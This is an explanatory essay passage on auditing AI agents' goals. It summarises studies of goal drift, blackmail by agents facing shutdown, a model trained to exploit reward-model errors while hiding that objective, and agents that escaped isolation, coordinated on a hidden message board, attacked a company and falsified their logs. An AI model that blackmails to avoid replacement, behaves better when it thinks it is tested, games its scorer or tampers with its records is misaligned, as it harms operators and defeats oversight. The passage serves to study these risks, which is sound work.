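In a harder test, the agent was told to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell shares it already had. In general, the agents were worse at undoing old investments than at choosing new ones. A likely cause is that models tend to continue patterns in their own past actions, but the experiments offer only suggestive evidence for this.

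At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what its goal was, and the answers largely agreed with its behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with the original one, whereas GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. This agreement between answers and behaviour is encouraging for people who rely on readable records. But these agents had no evident reason to hide their drift, so we can infer little from the result about an agent that conceals its plans. The study also covered only goals given in instructions, not goals a model might have acquired in training.

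*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure, all of the newer models kept to a strongly worded goal for 30 rounds, apart from small fluctuations. The researchers then gave each model the record of 30 rounds in which GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, had drifted, and had it take over from there. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the written goal.

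Modular systems constantly pass records between components, so this weakness matters more for them than for a single model that starts afresh. The purchasing company could install a better planner and find that it repeated the old one's habits because it read them in the memory file. Testing the new planner with an empty memory wouldn't reveal the problem. A second set of experiments, about the order in which a hospital sees its emergency patients, suggested that the influence of an inherited record varies a great deal between settings.

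Menon and colleagues also edited the goal partway through a run, as the auditor might. After each model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they changed the goal in its standing instructions to low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept buying for profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasoned first usually switched. Anyone reading the instructions of the models that failed to switch would have found a clearly stated goal that those models weren't pursuing.

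A follow-up test gave the agent contradictory goals, one in its standing instructions and the other in a message from the user. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the standing instructions in every run, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Results on this test poorly predicted how well a model resisted drift, so an auditor can't substitute a simple test of obedience for a test of drift.

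These are no longer the strongest models, and current ones may do better. The tests also use only two goals, which conflict directly, so they can't detect a preference that affects only a few choices.

### Threats that nobody asked for

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies where the agent could read and send email. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads company emails that show an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

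The researchers then ran variations of the scenario. In some, the agent's written goal conflicted with the company's new plans, and in others the agent faced replacement without any such conflict. Either condition alone could produce harmful behaviour. The second result matters more to anyone who hopes to read an agent's goals in its prompt, because nothing in the prompt told the agent to protect itself. Direct instructions not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

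The scenario left the agent few other ways to protect its position, and the figures come from tests of 2025 models in an artificial setting. They show that these models could act against their operators under the right conditions, but not how often they would do so in real work. It is also unclear whether the models were trying to survive or continuing a story that seemed to call for blackmail, since both would produce the same emails.

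In another result that resembles the furtive planner, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it thought it was in a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and what the model wrote may not have matched the reason for its behaviour. Even so, an auditor who sees good behaviour in a test should ask whether the model could tell it was being tested.

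### Looking for a hidden objective with and without the weights

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, set up a game in which the right answer was known. They trained a language model to pursue the unusual objective of exploiting errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Part of its training text described imaginary errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The model learned to add chocolate to recipes, and it also exploited errors that the text described but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It usually didn't disclose the objective when asked.

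Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

The fourth team could ask the model any question, which put it in a better position than someone who only reads logs. Its failure is therefore evidence against the idea that boundary records alone will reveal a hidden goal. But the experiment had only four teams and one model. The training data also contained documents describing the errors the model exploited, which gave the successful teams a clue they might not have if a goal arose by accident.

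Later work complicates the comparison. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic had AI agents investigate the same model. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and don't disclose them when asked. Its investigating agent did best with tools that work from outside the model, especially those that use other models to generate many varied prompts. Tools that examine a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but less.

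So access to the weights isn't always necessary or sufficient. The outside methods that worked involved asking the model new questions. The purchasing company could do this by testing its planner on thousands of varied orders, and would learn things it could never learn from the orders its staff happened to place.

### Motives in 70,000 messages

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to infer the agents' motives. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, describes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) what three researchers found when they examined the records at OpenAI's offices.

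About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers also had around 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their private chains of thought.

The agents' text suggested that most of them mainly wanted to learn about the program that would score their work, although someone who saw only their actions would probably guess that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. AI tools classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason. The tools classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The researchers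 didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

This interest came from a mistake. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. It would have been very hard to infer this belief from the agents' actions, and much of what they did makes little sense without it.

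The messages also showed that the agents were no longer following their written goal. The instructions allowed only one specified method, and they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But a simple goal such as "pass the test by any means" doesn't explain everything they did. When an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another refused because this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

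All this suggests that readable records are useful, at least after the event. But OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. A diagram of the system would have shown 1,200 separate agents with no interface between them, so someone who monitored only the designed interfaces would have missed the message board. METR had to match messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents also communicated in other places.

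The agents could also tamper with the log. In about 7% of the transcripts, they falsified what one of their tools appeared to do or return. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The agents did this because they thought the scorer would judge them by their transcripts. Any company that rewards or punishes its modules based on a log gives them a similar reason to tamper with it.

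The three investigators could not read everything themselves, because they had six days and many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5% of the agents under investigation. These readers made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that they lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

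The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. To find out, someone would have to put the same model in those circumstances, or a convincing imitation of them, and see what it did. METR couldn't do this with the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
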